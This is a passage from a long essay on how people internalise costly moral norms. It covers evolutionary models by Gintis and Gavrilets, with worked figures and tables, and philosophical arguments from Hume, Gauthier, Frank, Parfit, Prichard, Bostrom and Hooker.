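Once everyone has internalised the useful norm, that state appears to be stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a few people depart from it. Reaching that state is harder. Suppose that two parents of ordinary fitness have two children, and that one of the first internalisers marries someone who lacks the allele. With the figures above, the couple have 2 × 1.235 = 2.47 children. Only half of these inherit the allele, and only half of those adopt the norm, so the one internalising parent is replaced by an average of about 0.62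 internalising children. Starting from so few internalisers, the useful norm would have to slightly more than double its follower's fitness to spread. Gintis suggests that this obstacle could be overcome if internalisers tend to marry one another, if parents pass on the useful norm more than half the time, or if the capacity to internalise has other benefits.

### How costly the altruistic norm can be

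Gintis then added an altruistic norm, which helps the group but reduces its follower's fitness by a fraction s. Suppose 1,000 people can all internalise norms and all follow the useful one, and all but ten also follow the altruistic norm. If s is 0.05, the ten have slightly more children, so the next generation would contain 10/0.95, or about 10.5, non-altruists. If γ is 0.30, social pressure converts 30 per cent of them and leaves 7.4. Their number keeps falling, so altruism is stable. In general, this requires γ to be greater than s.

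So far, people in the model have adopted norms without considering whether they benefit from them. Gintis accepts that people sometimes treat norms as tools, and *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (2001) had already described people as moving towards norms with higher payoffs. He therefore added a tendency, α (alpha), to copy people who are doing better. Non-altruists do better than altruists, so while non-altruists are rare, each converts about α altruists, which multiplies the number of non-altruists by 1 + α. Altruism is now stable only if α is below (γ − s)/(1 − γ).

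In a population with hardly any altruists, social pressure wins them recruits while copying takes them away. There, the absence of altruism is stable if α is above (γ − s)/(1 + γ − s). With γ at 0.30, the two conditions give these limits:

| Cost of the altruistic norm (s) | Altruism is stable if α is below | Its absence is stable if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
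| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | never stable | always stable |

A norm that demands more sacrifice therefore survives under fewer conditions, and one that demands too much cannot survive at all. For some values of α, the outcome depends on how many people in the group are altruistic at the start. If s is 0.05 and α is 0.25, a group in which nearly everyone is altruistic will stay that way, but so will a group in which almost nobody is, even though the norm demands the same sacrifice in both.

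The benefit of the useful norm, t, doesn't appear in these conditions, but it keeps the capacity to internalise in the population. With Gintis's values for t and u, someone who follows both norms has a fitness of 1.235 × (1 − s), which falls below 1 once s exceeds about 0.19. A person who cannot internalise anything then does better, so natural selection should slowly remove the capacity, even if γ is greater than s. The formulas don't capture this because a rare allele nearly always occurs in people with only one copy, and one copy has no effect in this model. Simon's condition that docility must be beneficial overall therefore still matters.

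Gintis and Simon both see limits to what people can be taught. Gintis points out that no society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their need. He suggests that those who broke the rule gained too much, and others copied them. Simon mentions the Soviet Union's and China's failed attempts to create a selfless "new man". The skilled members who left the kibbutzim for better pay fit the same pattern.

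### A simulation of 256 groups

The condition that γ must exceed s doesn't require the costly norm to help anyone, so social pressure could also preserve a custom that harms its followers and everyone around them. To explain why altruistic norms mostly help the group, Gintis simulated 256 groups, each starting with 100 people and its own costly norm. If everyone in a group complied, the norm would change each member's fitness by between −1 and +1. Following it reduced the follower's own fitness by between 0.01 and 0.10. In each round, about 5 per cent of people moved to a neighbouring group and dropped the costly norm on arrival. When a group became too small, a copy of another group replaced it.

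| | At the start | After the simulation settled |
|---|---|---|
| People following their group's costly norm | 10% | over 85% |
| Average effect of the norm on members if all comply | about 0 | over 0.9 |
| Social pressure (γ), average | 0.30 | at least 0.45 |
| Copying of successful people (α), average | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The simulation always settled within 100 rounds, and no harmful norm survived. Groups with harmful norms lost out mainly because they grew more slowly. Copying successful people became rarer because it undermines the norms that benefit the group, even though it benefits the person who does it.

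The surviving norms increased everyone's fitness by about 0.9, and following them reduced each follower's fitness by only a small fraction of that. By payoff, they were norms of mutual advantage, and the harmful norms that disappeared were self-sacrificial. The simulation therefore helps to explain why people follow norms of mutual advantage. It gives no reason to expect a norm to spread if it leaves its own group worse off, even if it does a lot of good elsewhere. For example, a norm of sparing animals would have fared badly if it had reduced the group's fitness.

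The outcome also required people to marry within their own type, rather than at random, at least an eighth of the time on average. When more than a fifth of the population moved in each round, groups with no internalised norms could survive.

### Cheap punishment and the habit of honesty

If contributing to a joint project costs too much for people to internalise it as a norm, they may still internalise a norm of punishing those who don't contribute. Gintis argues that punishing costs each person less because many people share the work and few offend. Suppose that contributing costs 0.30, that 80 per cent of a group are willing to punish, and that 5 per cent shirk. If a punishment costs as much to inflict as to suffer, deterring the shirkers costs each punisher 0.05 × 0.30/0.8, or about 0.02. With γ at 0.30, the norm of contributing could not survive any copying, but the norm of punishing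 could survive with α as high as 0.40. Selfish people would then contribute to avoid being punished.

Gintis ends by suggesting that people may find an altruistic norm easier to internalise if it resembles a useful one. Telling the truth usually benefits the speaker, so people may easily move from thinking that honesty is useful to thinking that lying is wrong. Someone who believes lying is wrong will tell the truth even when a lie would serve her better. Similarly, a reputation for retaliating against people who hurt us is usually useful, and retaliation may develop into the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment whoever their victims are. *Language, altruism and docility* (2004) applies Simon's idea to another kind of helpful speech, in which the speaker passes on information that benefits only the listener.

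This is a reasonable guess, but it does not follow from the model, in which a child acquires each norm independently, regardless of how similar the norms are. The evidence from other norms is mixed. A prudential rule can become a moral one, as the rule against smoking did for many Americans. But one of the car-sharing experiments suggests that telling people that following a norm benefits them may sometimes keep them from seeing it as a moral matter.

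### Which way the pressure runs

In Gintis's model, social pressure turns non-altruists into altruists but never the reverse. If it worked equally in both directions, about three of the 10.5 non-altruists in the group of 1,000 would still become altruists, but about three altruists would become non-altruists. This would leave 10.5 non-altruists instead of 7.4, and their number would keep rising each generation. Any cost, however small, would then make altruism unstable.

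The assumption has some justification, because Gintis's non-altruists have no norm to promote, and adults rarely urge children to be selfish. But the selfish message in House and colleagues' experiment had some effect on children, and people also learn from what those around them do.

*Modelling social norms* describes a later model by Gavrilets in which influence can make people more or less demanding of themselves. After each decision, a person's view of what is right moves towards what she did, what her peers did and what an authority recommends. Suppose she thinks it right to give 50, but she gave 30, her peers gave 20 and the authority recommends 60. If each influence moves her view a tenth of the way towards it, she now thinks it right to give 50 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 46. The amount falls because her own behaviour and her peers' lower it by more than the authority raises it.

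People also have to apply the pressure, by teaching and shunning. Gintis concedes in a footnote that doing so usually leaves them worse off and benefits others, so it is itself altruistic. Simon includes such efforts among the altruistic behaviours that docile people learn.

### Telling costly lessons from useful ones

Simon's argument and Gintis's both depend on learners who can't easily tell which lessons benefit them. Simon thought that people judge this very imperfectly, and that anyone who examined every lesson closely would lose much of the advantage of learning from others. Even when someone realises that a norm works against her, guilt and shame may make her follow it. Gintis adds that it isn't obvious which norms benefit the follower. People have often believed, for example, that immoral acts cause disease, just as dirt does. He doubts that a gene could make people immune to altruistic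 norms in general, because these norms share no feature that such a gene could respond to.

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman object in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) that many altruistic acts obviously require sacrifice. A group hunt takes time, a person who doesn't steal goes without something she could have had, and going to war is dangerous. They find it more plausible that people copy others when choosing between options they already know something about.

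The experiments with children and adults mostly support this objection. Smith's youngest children endorsed equal sharing but kept most of their stickers, and DeScioli's participants quickly came to favour the fairness rule that paid them more. Simon's idea works better for norms whose costs are hidden or slow to appear, such as a food taboo that gradually weakens people's health. When the cost is obvious, learners may need more persuading, for instance by a teacher who makes the sacrifice himself.

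*Simon's Selection Theory* examines another assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals. If a community teaches bad farming and useless medicine, docility brings its members little benefit, and even a little altruism can leave them worse off than if they were not docile.

### Weighing a norm against its cost

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) criticise the earlier approach for equating internalisation with blind copying and largely ignoring what a behaviour costs people and how much they value it. This is slightly unfair to Gintis, since α makes payoffs matter. But in his model, a person who has internalised a norm follows it on every occasion until she drops it. She never weighs it against a particular temptation, so the model leaves out cases like the diner who believes in tipping but keeps the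 money.

People in Gavrilets and Richerson's model do weigh a norm against their material payoff. Each person has an inherited trait, h, between 0 and 1, that sets how much the norm matters to her relative to the payoff. For example, contributing to a group project might lower her material payoff by 0.2, while her group's norm gives contributing a value of 0.5. In a simplified version of the model, she contributes if 0.5 × h is greater than 0.2 × (1 − h), which means h must be above about 0.29. If the others would punish her for shirking by lowering her payoff by more than 0.2, she contributes even if h is 0.

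At the start, no one gives any weight to norms. People can contribute to group projects and punish those who don't. According to NIMBioS, a research institute for mathematical biology, some projects pit a group against nature and others against a rival group.

People evolved to care about norms under a wide range of conditions. This happened much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders, but promoting contributions alone was not effective. Gintis's calculation had also favoured punishment. Most people ended up giving norms an intermediate weight, but in some cases a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of the harm to themselves, and others ignored norms completely. If real populations are similar, studies of devoted fighters may describe an unusual kind of person.

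*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends this model and shows how a more demanding norm can lead to less cooperation. The researchers simulated groups of 16 people over 30,000 generations, and varied the values that internalisers placed on contributing and punishing. When both values were 0.5, cooperation became common. When they raised the value of contributing to 1.0 and left punishing at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated. They think this is because people who had internalised the stronger norm contributed while others took advantage of them. The internalisers then left fewer descendants, and concern for norms never became established.

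A norm that benefits a group as a whole may not benefit everyone in it. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* models groups whose members first produce something together and then fight in pairs over the shares. Winning raises a member's rank, which affects later decisions about whether to contribute and fight. In the model, groups whose members began as equals became cooperative but hierarchical. A norm of contributing could benefit people near the top of such a group while leaving those near the bottom worse off.

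### Few internalisers, or conformity first

Odouard and colleagues gave their internalisers no useful norm to offset the costly one. An internaliser in their model moves towards always cooperating while most of her group cooperates, and otherwise drifts back towards calculating what benefits her most. On average, half of all actions go unseen, and anyone caught shirking loses their share of what the group produced. Suppose that cooperating costs 1, the share is worth 1.5 and the chance of being seen is 0.3. Someone who only calculates will shirk, because the average loss from shirking is 0.45, which is less than the cost of cooperating. An internaliser who has moved 60 per cent of the way towards always cooperating treats that cost as only 0.4, so she cooperates.

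Internalisers began as 2 per cent of the population, and their average share never exceeded half. Where they made the most difference, it was about 10 per cent. When the benefits of cooperation were neither very low nor very high, their presence often at least doubled cooperation, not counting what people did by mistake. Most of the increase came from people who had not internalised anything. Internalisers follow the majority, so they push groups towards either full cooperation or none, which may help the cooperative groups outcompete the others.

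Gintis would expect internalisation to stay rare without useful norms to support it, but the two models differ in so many other ways that comparing them proves little. The result also means that high compliance is poor evidence of how many people have internalised a norm, since a small minority who have internalised it may be enough to keep the others cooperating.

Conformity could have prepared the way for internalised norms. People may have copied the majority long before they faced problems of cooperation, because it is often a good way to learn what to eat or how to make something. In an extension of Gavrilets and Richerson's model that started with a population of moderate conformists, about 60 per cent of people cooperated even if the group attached no moral value to contributing or punishing. With this starting population, the demanding norm that had failed before led more than 70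 per cent to cooperate. In many runs, conformity sustained cooperation at first, but people then internalised the norm of punishing and conformity faded. Societies that relied on punishment averaged 86 per cent cooperation, compared with 39 per cent for those that relied on conformity.

Conformity can preserve selfishness too. *Is culture what makes us cooperate?* describes work by Lehmann and colleagues in which conformity could sustain altruism once it was established but prevented it from arising. The effect of conformity depends largely on how children acquire their initial behaviour. In the simulations that started with conformists, each new generation took up its initial behaviour at random. When the researchers instead had children start by copying their parents, as they do in Gintis's model, conformity kept people shirking once shirking had become common.

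## Gauthier's argument: accepting a constraint because it pays

In Gintis's model and its successors, people take up norms from parents and neighbours without asking whether they should. Philosophers have long asked whether a self-interested adult who did stop to think about it could have good reason to take up a norm that will sometimes work against her. They use reasoning and invented cases, instead of experiments, to argue about whether she would endorse such a norm and keep it when nobody is watching.

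David Hume described the difficulty in 1751 in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He thought kindness and good manners plainly benefit the people who have them, but he was less sure about honesty. Hume's "sensible knave" agrees that society could not survive if nobody respected property, but sees that one theft or broken promise will not destroy it. The knave therefore follows the rules in general but breaks them whenever he can safely gain by it.

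Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. Most people, he said, dislike treachery too much for any profit to make up for it. Knaves who mean to cheat only a little tend to give in to a larger temptation, and then nobody trusts them again. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". According to *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013), this is an argument from pleasure, in which a life of modest wealth and study is more enjoyable and more secure than the knave's. But a man who feels no reluctance to cheat can cheat and still think well of himself. Honesty brings peace of mind to people who have already internalised it, so this benefit doesn't show why the knave should internalise it.

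### Choosing a disposition

A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had imagined a similar character, the Fool, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes's answer was political, a ruler strong enough to punish people who break their word. As Uzan-Milofsky (2006) explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people hold themselves to their agreements because it is rational to do so.

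The philosopher David Gauthier gave that answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He starts with people who care only about their own gains and face the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier calls the knave, who works out each time what will benefit him most, a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser also wants to do well, but she cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, provided the terms are fair and everyone gains. She keeps her side even if she could safely cheat, and defects only against people she expects to defect. She behaves like Bicchieri's norm follower, but she adopted the rule because it benefits her.

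Accepting a constraint benefits a person because others can often tell what kind of person she is. They will make agreements with her that they would never make with someone they recognised as a knave, and a knave whom everyone recognises has nobody to cheat. We therefore have to judge each kind of person by how well they do over many such meetings.

The knave might hope to do better by being sincerely honest nearly all the time and switching his honesty off when he can cheat unseen. In his Oxford thesis, *Why Should I Be Moral?*, Brad Hooker (1986) doubts that most people can adjust their desires so finely. He imagines Catherine, a student who loves going to lectures outside her subject. Her enthusiasm makes her life much richer, but it sometimes leads her to attend so many that she falls ill. If she cared less about learning, she would get more rest but be bored. She can't keep the strong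 desire and switch it off whenever she needs rest. If honesty is like this, people have to choose between whole dispositions and accept the drawbacks of the one they choose.

### When constraint pays

In the dilemma, someone who cooperates while the other defects scores 0, and the defector scores 1. If both defect, each scores u1, and if both cooperate, each scores u2, which is larger than u1 but smaller than 1. A share r of the population is constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained person meets a knave, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, in which case she cooperates and he defects. Otherwise both defect.

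Someone who always ended up in mutual defection would average u1. A constrained person gains u2 − u1 over that when she meets and recognises another constrained person, which happens with probability rp. She loses u1 when a knave fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her average is therefore:

u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)q × u1

A knave gains 1 − u1 when he meets a constrained person and fools her, which happens with probability rq. His average is:

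u1 + rq(1 − u1)

Constraint pays if her average is higher than his, that is, if rp(u2 − u1) is greater than rq(1 − u1) + (1 − r)q × u1. Dividing both sides by rq(u2 − u1) gives the condition:

p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1))

The ratio p/q measures how well constrained people can tell each other from knaves. The first term on the right compares what a successful cheat gains with what two honest people gain by cooperating. The second term reflects what knaves take from constrained people, and it grows as constrained people become rarer.

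Suppose that u1 is 1/3, u2 is 2/3 and half the population is constrained. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must be above 3. If constrained people recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and knaves fool them 20 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and constraint pays. If knaves fool them 40 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 2, and the knaves do better. The next table keeps the first pair of figures (80 and 20 per cent) and varies the share of constrained people:

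| Constrained share of the population (r) | p/q must exceed | Constrained person's average | Knave's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 21 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

With this much skill at telling people apart, constraint leaves a person better off only if more than a third of the population is already constrained. The first person to adopt it would therefore lose out. If people moved towards whichever disposition served them better, constraint would spread in a population above that threshold and decline in one below it. Similarly, altruism could persist or fail in Gintis's model depending on where a group began.

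The calculation also treats r as a fixed number. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines the argument to allow for accidental exploitation, but concludes that it works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also deciding whether to be constrained, each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to choose, which the inequality doesn't account for.

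### Emotions that other people can see

Knaves also have a reason to learn to look honest, which would raise q. The economist Robert Frank, who collected the cases of tipping and returned wallets, argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions make honesty hard to fake. In one of his examples, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase. The man would lose $300 in earnings by going to court, so if he considers only the money, he will let the thief keep it, and a thief who knows this can take it safely. A man known for his temper would go to court anyway, so the thief leaves his briefcase alone and he never loses the $300. Similarly, if someone would feel very guilty after cheating, other people can trust her with money that nobody will count.

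The feeling protects people only if others can detect it. Frank pointed to signs such as blushing, tone of voice and the movement of facial muscles that few people can control at will. For most people, the easiest way to look like someone who would feel guilty is to be one. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the idea by letting students talk for half an hour before privately playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The students predicted their partners' choices better than chance, though they made many mistakes. Frank did not expect cheats to die out, because when almost everyone is honest, people stop checking, and a good actor can do well until cheats become common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

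Frank also differs from Gauthier on how a person comes to be constrained. Frank's honest people have feelings that come from temperament and upbringing, whereas Gauthier's people reason their way to the constraint. Gauthier believed that people can examine and change how they make decisions. Uzan-Milofsky argues that calculation alone cannot constrain people, because those who accept a constraint for gain will naturally follow their own interest once the two conflict. She also thinks that Gauthier smuggled impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person, so that his bargainers were moral before they began. From 1993, Gauthier no longer defended the theory in his book, though he went on looking for a way to derive morality from agreement. If Frank is right, reasoning can show someone which feelings are worth having, but she still has to acquire them.

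### A good disposition and a foolish act

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but denied that this makes every act it leads to rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats cannot work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, someone may have been rational to become honest and yet act irrationally when she keeps a promise she could safely break.

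In a 1984 article that Hooker quotes, Gauthier claimed that it is rational to carry out an intention exactly when forming it served one's interests. This seems too broad. The article was about nuclear deterrence, where the principle implies that a country that was right to threaten retaliation sincerely should retaliate if the threat fails, even though retaliation would then help nobody. Gauthier later came to think that it is rational to keep an agreement that the other side has also kept, but not to carry out a failed threat. Someone who keeps such an agreement ends up with u2, which is better than the u1 she would have had without any agreement, while carrying out a failed threat leaves a person worse off than if he had never made it.

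Someone can internalise honesty regardless of who wins this argument, since she may keep promises for their own sake even if philosophers call that irrational. But the argument could affect how long she stays honest. If Parfit convinced her, she might come to see her honesty as a useful quirk and look for ways around it when the stakes were high.

### People with nothing to offer

When half the population is constrained, the right-hand side of the inequality simplifies to 1/(u2 − u1), so the required p/q depends only on how much two people gain by cooperating. It must be above 3 if they gain 1/3, and above 20 if they gain 0.05. Cooperating with someone who can contribute nothing produces no gain, so constraint is never advantageous and the argument leaves that person out. Gauthier accepted that animals, future generations and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based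 on mutual benefit.

Gauthier did limit what people may do to one another before they agree to anything. His limit, adapted from John Locke, forbids making others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off oneself. The baseline is how the other person would have fared in one's absence. Someone who dumps waste in a river therefore owes compensation to a fisherman downstream, who would otherwise have had clean water. But as Lehning (1990) points out in *Right Constraints?*, Gauthier forbids only worsening someone's situation, not failing to improve it. He imagined sixteen Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, some strong, clever and well supplied, others weak, slow and short of food, and held that the lucky ones owe the others nothing.

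Even this limit depends on what the stronger party expects to gain. Uzan-Milofsky asks why the man upstream should stop polluting, since he is in no danger himself. Gauthier answers that the polluter will want the fisherman as a partner later, and that mutual benefit comes first when the limit conflicts with it. So a man who has nothing to sell and no means of retaliating cannot count on the limit to protect him.

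The philosopher Gregory Kavka replied that the poor can offer the rich peace. The poor may turn to robbery or revolution if the rich treat them badly enough, and desperate countries may start wars. Hooker objects that this gives the rich a reason to help as a class, but each rich person would still prefer the others to pay. Policing may also cost the rich less than welfare.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, accepts that powerful people have more say over which norms a group adopts, but he thinks norms that protect the weak can still arise. One faction of an elite may seek the wider population's support to defeat another, or altruistic people may use their influence. Rivalry within the elite helps only those whose support is worth having. Altruists could protect anyone, but this route depends on people who already care about the weak for reasons other than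 self-interest.

### The wrong kind of reason

Even if Gauthier had convinced the knave, the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard would have said that the knave still hadn't learned why he ought to be honest. In a passage that Hooker quotes, Prichard says that a thoughtful person sooner or later notices that his obligations are irksome and require him to sacrifice his interests, and then asks whether there is really any reason to meet them. In a 1912 essay, Prichard argued that philosophers who reply by showing that duty is in a person's interest have answered a different question. They may make him want to keep his promise, but they haven't shown that he ought to. Someone persuaded this way would be like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep her customers.

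In *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Moore explains why the appeal to interest is still attractive. Nobody finds it puzzling that people pursue their own interests, so if moral rules further those interests, it is easy to explain why people would follow them. Prichard could accept that this explains why people comply and still say that morality is a different matter.

A norm that always benefited its followers might even be harder to follow for its own sake. In *Morality and Prudence*, Fremstedal (2017) argues that if virtue and self-interest always coincided, people would confuse the usefulness of virtue with its value in itself, and that conflicts between the two help them see the difference. But Fremstedal also adopts the philosopher Robert Adams's thesis that moral motivation weakens when people see morality as seriously and inescapably opposed to their own happiness. Fremstedal finds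 some support for this in reports that concentration camps demoralised almost all their prisoners. That is poor evidence, because hunger and terror would demoralise people whether or not they were giving anything up for morality. If both claims are right, though, people should find it easiest to internalise norms that usually benefit them but sometimes don't, and honesty seems to be one of these.

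### How a means becomes an end

Prichard's objection is most damaging if the reason that led someone to a norm stays her reason for following it. Hooker gives an example in which the reason changes. A man faces life in a cell with two people he cares nothing about. He thinks life would be more pleasant if he did care, so he begs the prison psychologists to make him care, by hypnosis or any other means. Twenty years later he has a chance to escape, but only by doing his cellmates great harm. If the treatment worked, he will now feel torn. He acquired the desire for his own benefit, but it is a desire for them to do well. Hooker contrasts this with wanting a painful operation, a wish that disappears as soon as the patient learns that the operation won't help. The prisoner's concern is intrinsic because it doesn't depend on benefiting him.

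John Stuart Mill thought this happens without hypnotists. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he used the example of money, which people first want only for what it will buy. After years of connecting it with those pleasures, some come to want it for itself and would rather keep it than spend it. He thought people come to love virtue in the same way, first because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and later for its own sake. He added that the love of virtue makes a person a blessing to others, unlike the love of money, which often makes him a nuisance.

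Through a process Bostrom calls "intrinsification", something that reliably leads to later rewards may eventually become valuable to a person in itself. He thinks that particular emotions and biases help this happen with morality, and that psychopaths may lack them. A psychopath might predict quite well what will anger other people, yet want to avoid it only to stay out of trouble. This describes Hume's knave, and it suggests that some people could follow all of Gauthier's reasoning without becoming more honest.

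Neither Mill nor Bostrom offers experimental evidence, and the experiments with rewards give their views only limited support. Lepper's promised certificate weakened an existing motive instead of creating a new one, and the Utah children may have kept eating extra fruit only out of habit. However, Mill and Bostrom describe rewards that recur for years, which these experiments did not test.

It also matters whether people are rewarded for following a norm or for appearing to follow it. As Hooker points out, legal penalties and other people's disapproval directly enforce only the appearance of obeying the rules. A child whose parents praise her whenever she seems honest might come to value a good reputation for its own sake and still be willing to lie in secret. But if honesty is hard to fake, as Frank argues, then a person who wants a good reputation mostly has to be honest, and honesty itself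 becomes the reliable way to earn the reward.

The answer to Prichard therefore only partly succeeds. The former knave may have started keeping promises because it benefited him, but if he now cares about keeping them, he has internalised the norm as fully as anyone. Prichard, however, was asking for a justification. If a friend asks the man why he ought to keep a promise that requires a sacrifice, he can reply that he has come to care about promises. That explains why he will keep it but doesn't show that he should. The same process could have made him care about a pointless or cruel rule if the people around him had rewarded him for following it.

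### How far self-interest reaches

Hooker also asks which moral desires a person would choose if she wanted only the best life for herself. She would want to care about some other people, because nearly everyone needs affection, people are more likely to give it to those who seem to care about them, and few can keep pretending for years. But this gives her a reason to love only her family and friends, and perhaps her neighbours, not strangers. Hooker observes that some of the worst villains have strong feelings for a few people.

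She would also want to enjoy keeping her society's main rules, since she will usually have to keep them anyway. But Hooker doubts that she would want this desire to always outweigh her others. A completely reliable conscience would give her a little more satisfaction than a fairly strong one, but it would deny her every large gain she could have made by cheating. Someone who would feel dreadful about fiddling her taxes is probably better off paying them, but even for her, a big enough fraud could be worth the guilt. Hooker admits that he is speculating about what most people are like.

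His prudent person is honest up to a point, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates whenever the terms are fair and the partner is reliable. Which of them does better depends on what other people can detect. If they can tell that the prudent person has a breaking point, and roughly where it is, they will trust her with small sums but not large ones, and she may wish she had no breaking point. If they notice only that she is generally honest, she can keep their trust and occasionally gain a fortune by cheating.

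A self-interested person also has reason to adopt whatever rules her society enforces, however unjust. In a society that punishes people for sheltering runaway slaves, she would benefit from becoming someone who is glad to hand them over. Self-interest can therefore lead people to internalise harmful norms as well as good ones. It can also lead them to adopt norms that protect animals or future generations, who will never reciprocate, but only where enough other people already insist on those norms, so it does not explain why the first people insisted on them.

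Gauthier's bargainers would have no reason to agree to a self-sacrificial norm, but they might still come to accept one indirectly. In a note, Hooker mentions Gilbert Harman's suggestion that the concern and respect people develop for certain others tend to generalise to more people. A prisoner who has learned to care about his cellmates may also come to care about the man in the next cell, who can do nothing for him. Bostrom thinks concern for beings who have no part in making the norms could arise in a similar way.

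Bostrom doubts, however, that people can go on acting against their own rewards indefinitely. He compares the conscious self to a village elder with no physical strength, whom the villagers obey as long as he manages their affairs tolerably well. The elder can order them to make sacrifices, but if the sacrifices never bring any return, they will eventually depose him or make him change course. Only someone with an abnormally strong will could keep this up indefinitely. Norms that make their followers miserable can still arise, Bostrom thinks, because people look noble when they speak up for them. But the more such a norm frustrates people, the more they will support a reformer who proposes to relax it.

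## Hooker's rule-consequentialism: counting the cost of teaching a norm

Bostrom's village elder can demand only so much before the villagers turn against him. Brad Hooker thinks a similar limit helps determine what is right. In his thesis he asked which moral desires a self-interested person would choose, but he later asked which rules would do the most good for everyone. On his view, breaking a very beneficial rule may not be wrong if people could learn to follow it only at enormous cost. For Hooker, teaching a rule means getting nearly everyone to learn it, endorse it, comply with it and keep to it, so the cost of teaching it covers several measures of how easy it is to adopt. Hooker and his critics argue about this cost without measuring it.

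### The ideal code

Hooker's rule-consequentialism, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the greatest expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. The calculation includes all the costs of getting people to internalise the code.

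Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that those costs include time, effort and psychological turmoil. They recur with every generation because infants are always born about equally selfish. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker calls very young children the "raw material" of moral education. The children mostly want to feel immediate pleasure and to be like their parents, and adults have to make them willing to give things up for others.

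To make children completely impartial, adults would have to teach them to give up any benefit whenever someone else would gain slightly more from it. Hooker doubts that people can care as much about strangers as about their families. The only way to make people impartial might be to weaken their love for family and friends, which would leave them caring only weakly about anyone. He thinks people would probably be happier if they cared strongly about a few others and weakly about the rest.

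Suppose that three codes differ only in how much of their income they tell well-off people to give to the poor. The benefit of each code is what the poor gain minus what the givers lose, in units of well-being:

| Share of income to give | Benefit | Teaching cost | Net value | Net value if teaching costs half as much | Net value if teaching costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 |
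| 10% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 55 | −80 |

Teaching costs affect how much a woman must give, even if the poor need her money just as much. With the original costs, the 10 per cent code is best, so she does nothing wrong by giving a tenth of her income. The best code changes once the costs fall by more than a third. If new teaching methods halved them, the 50 per cent code would be best, and giving only a tenth would be wrong. If the costs doubled, she would have to give only 1 per cent.

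Hooker excludes future generations whose nature has been changed by genetic engineering or other technology. So on his view, better schools could make morality more demanding, but engineering future people to be more generous would not change the duties of people like us.

Hooker doesn't set a percentage. He thinks the best code tells people to help those in greater need, even if their sacrifices become significant over a lifetime, but also lets them count what they have already given. Without that allowance, well-off people might have to keep giving until they were poor, because another £50 is a small loss to most of them when each gift is considered on its own. Even with the allowance, the best code requires some sacrifice, because the rule covers strangers who will never repay the giver.

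### Guilt and virtue as incentives

In *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (2001), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell model a similar problem mathematically. They ask how a society would use feelings of guilt and virtue to make its members as well off as possible, counting the feelings themselves as part of how well off people are.

In the model, an act gives a person a benefit u and causes other people a harm h. Ignoring moral feelings, society does best if she acts only when u is greater than h. Adults can teach her to feel guilt g if she acts and virtue v if she refrains, so she acts only if u is greater than g + v. Suppose that a lie would benefit her by 3 and harm others by 10. Expecting a guilt of 3 is just enough to stop her, so she never feels the guilt, and society is better off by 7. If she will face this temptation five times, teaching her to feel guilty is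 worthwhile as long as the burden of teaching her is less than 35.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that each further unit of guilt is harder to instil. Enforcing a norm takes enough guilt to match what a person gives up by following it, which is a reason to expect norms that demand more sacrifice to be harder to teach. A prudential norm should need no guilt, since it already benefits the person who follows it.

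Yet people do feel guilty about overeating or failing to save. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that imprudence may distress other people, or lead them to spend money helping. They also suggest that people lack self-control, as if a person's present self were harming her future self. A norm that benefits its follower may therefore need moral teaching too, especially if the benefit comes years later.

The model becomes more realistic when a rule covers a broad class of acts, since nobody could teach a child a separate rule for every possible lie. Suppose that she learns to feel a guilt of 4 about any lie:

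| She gains | Others lose | Does the lie do more good than harm? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | No | Tells the truth |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Tells the truth |
| 6 | 10 | No | Lies and feels guilty |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | Lies and feels guilty |

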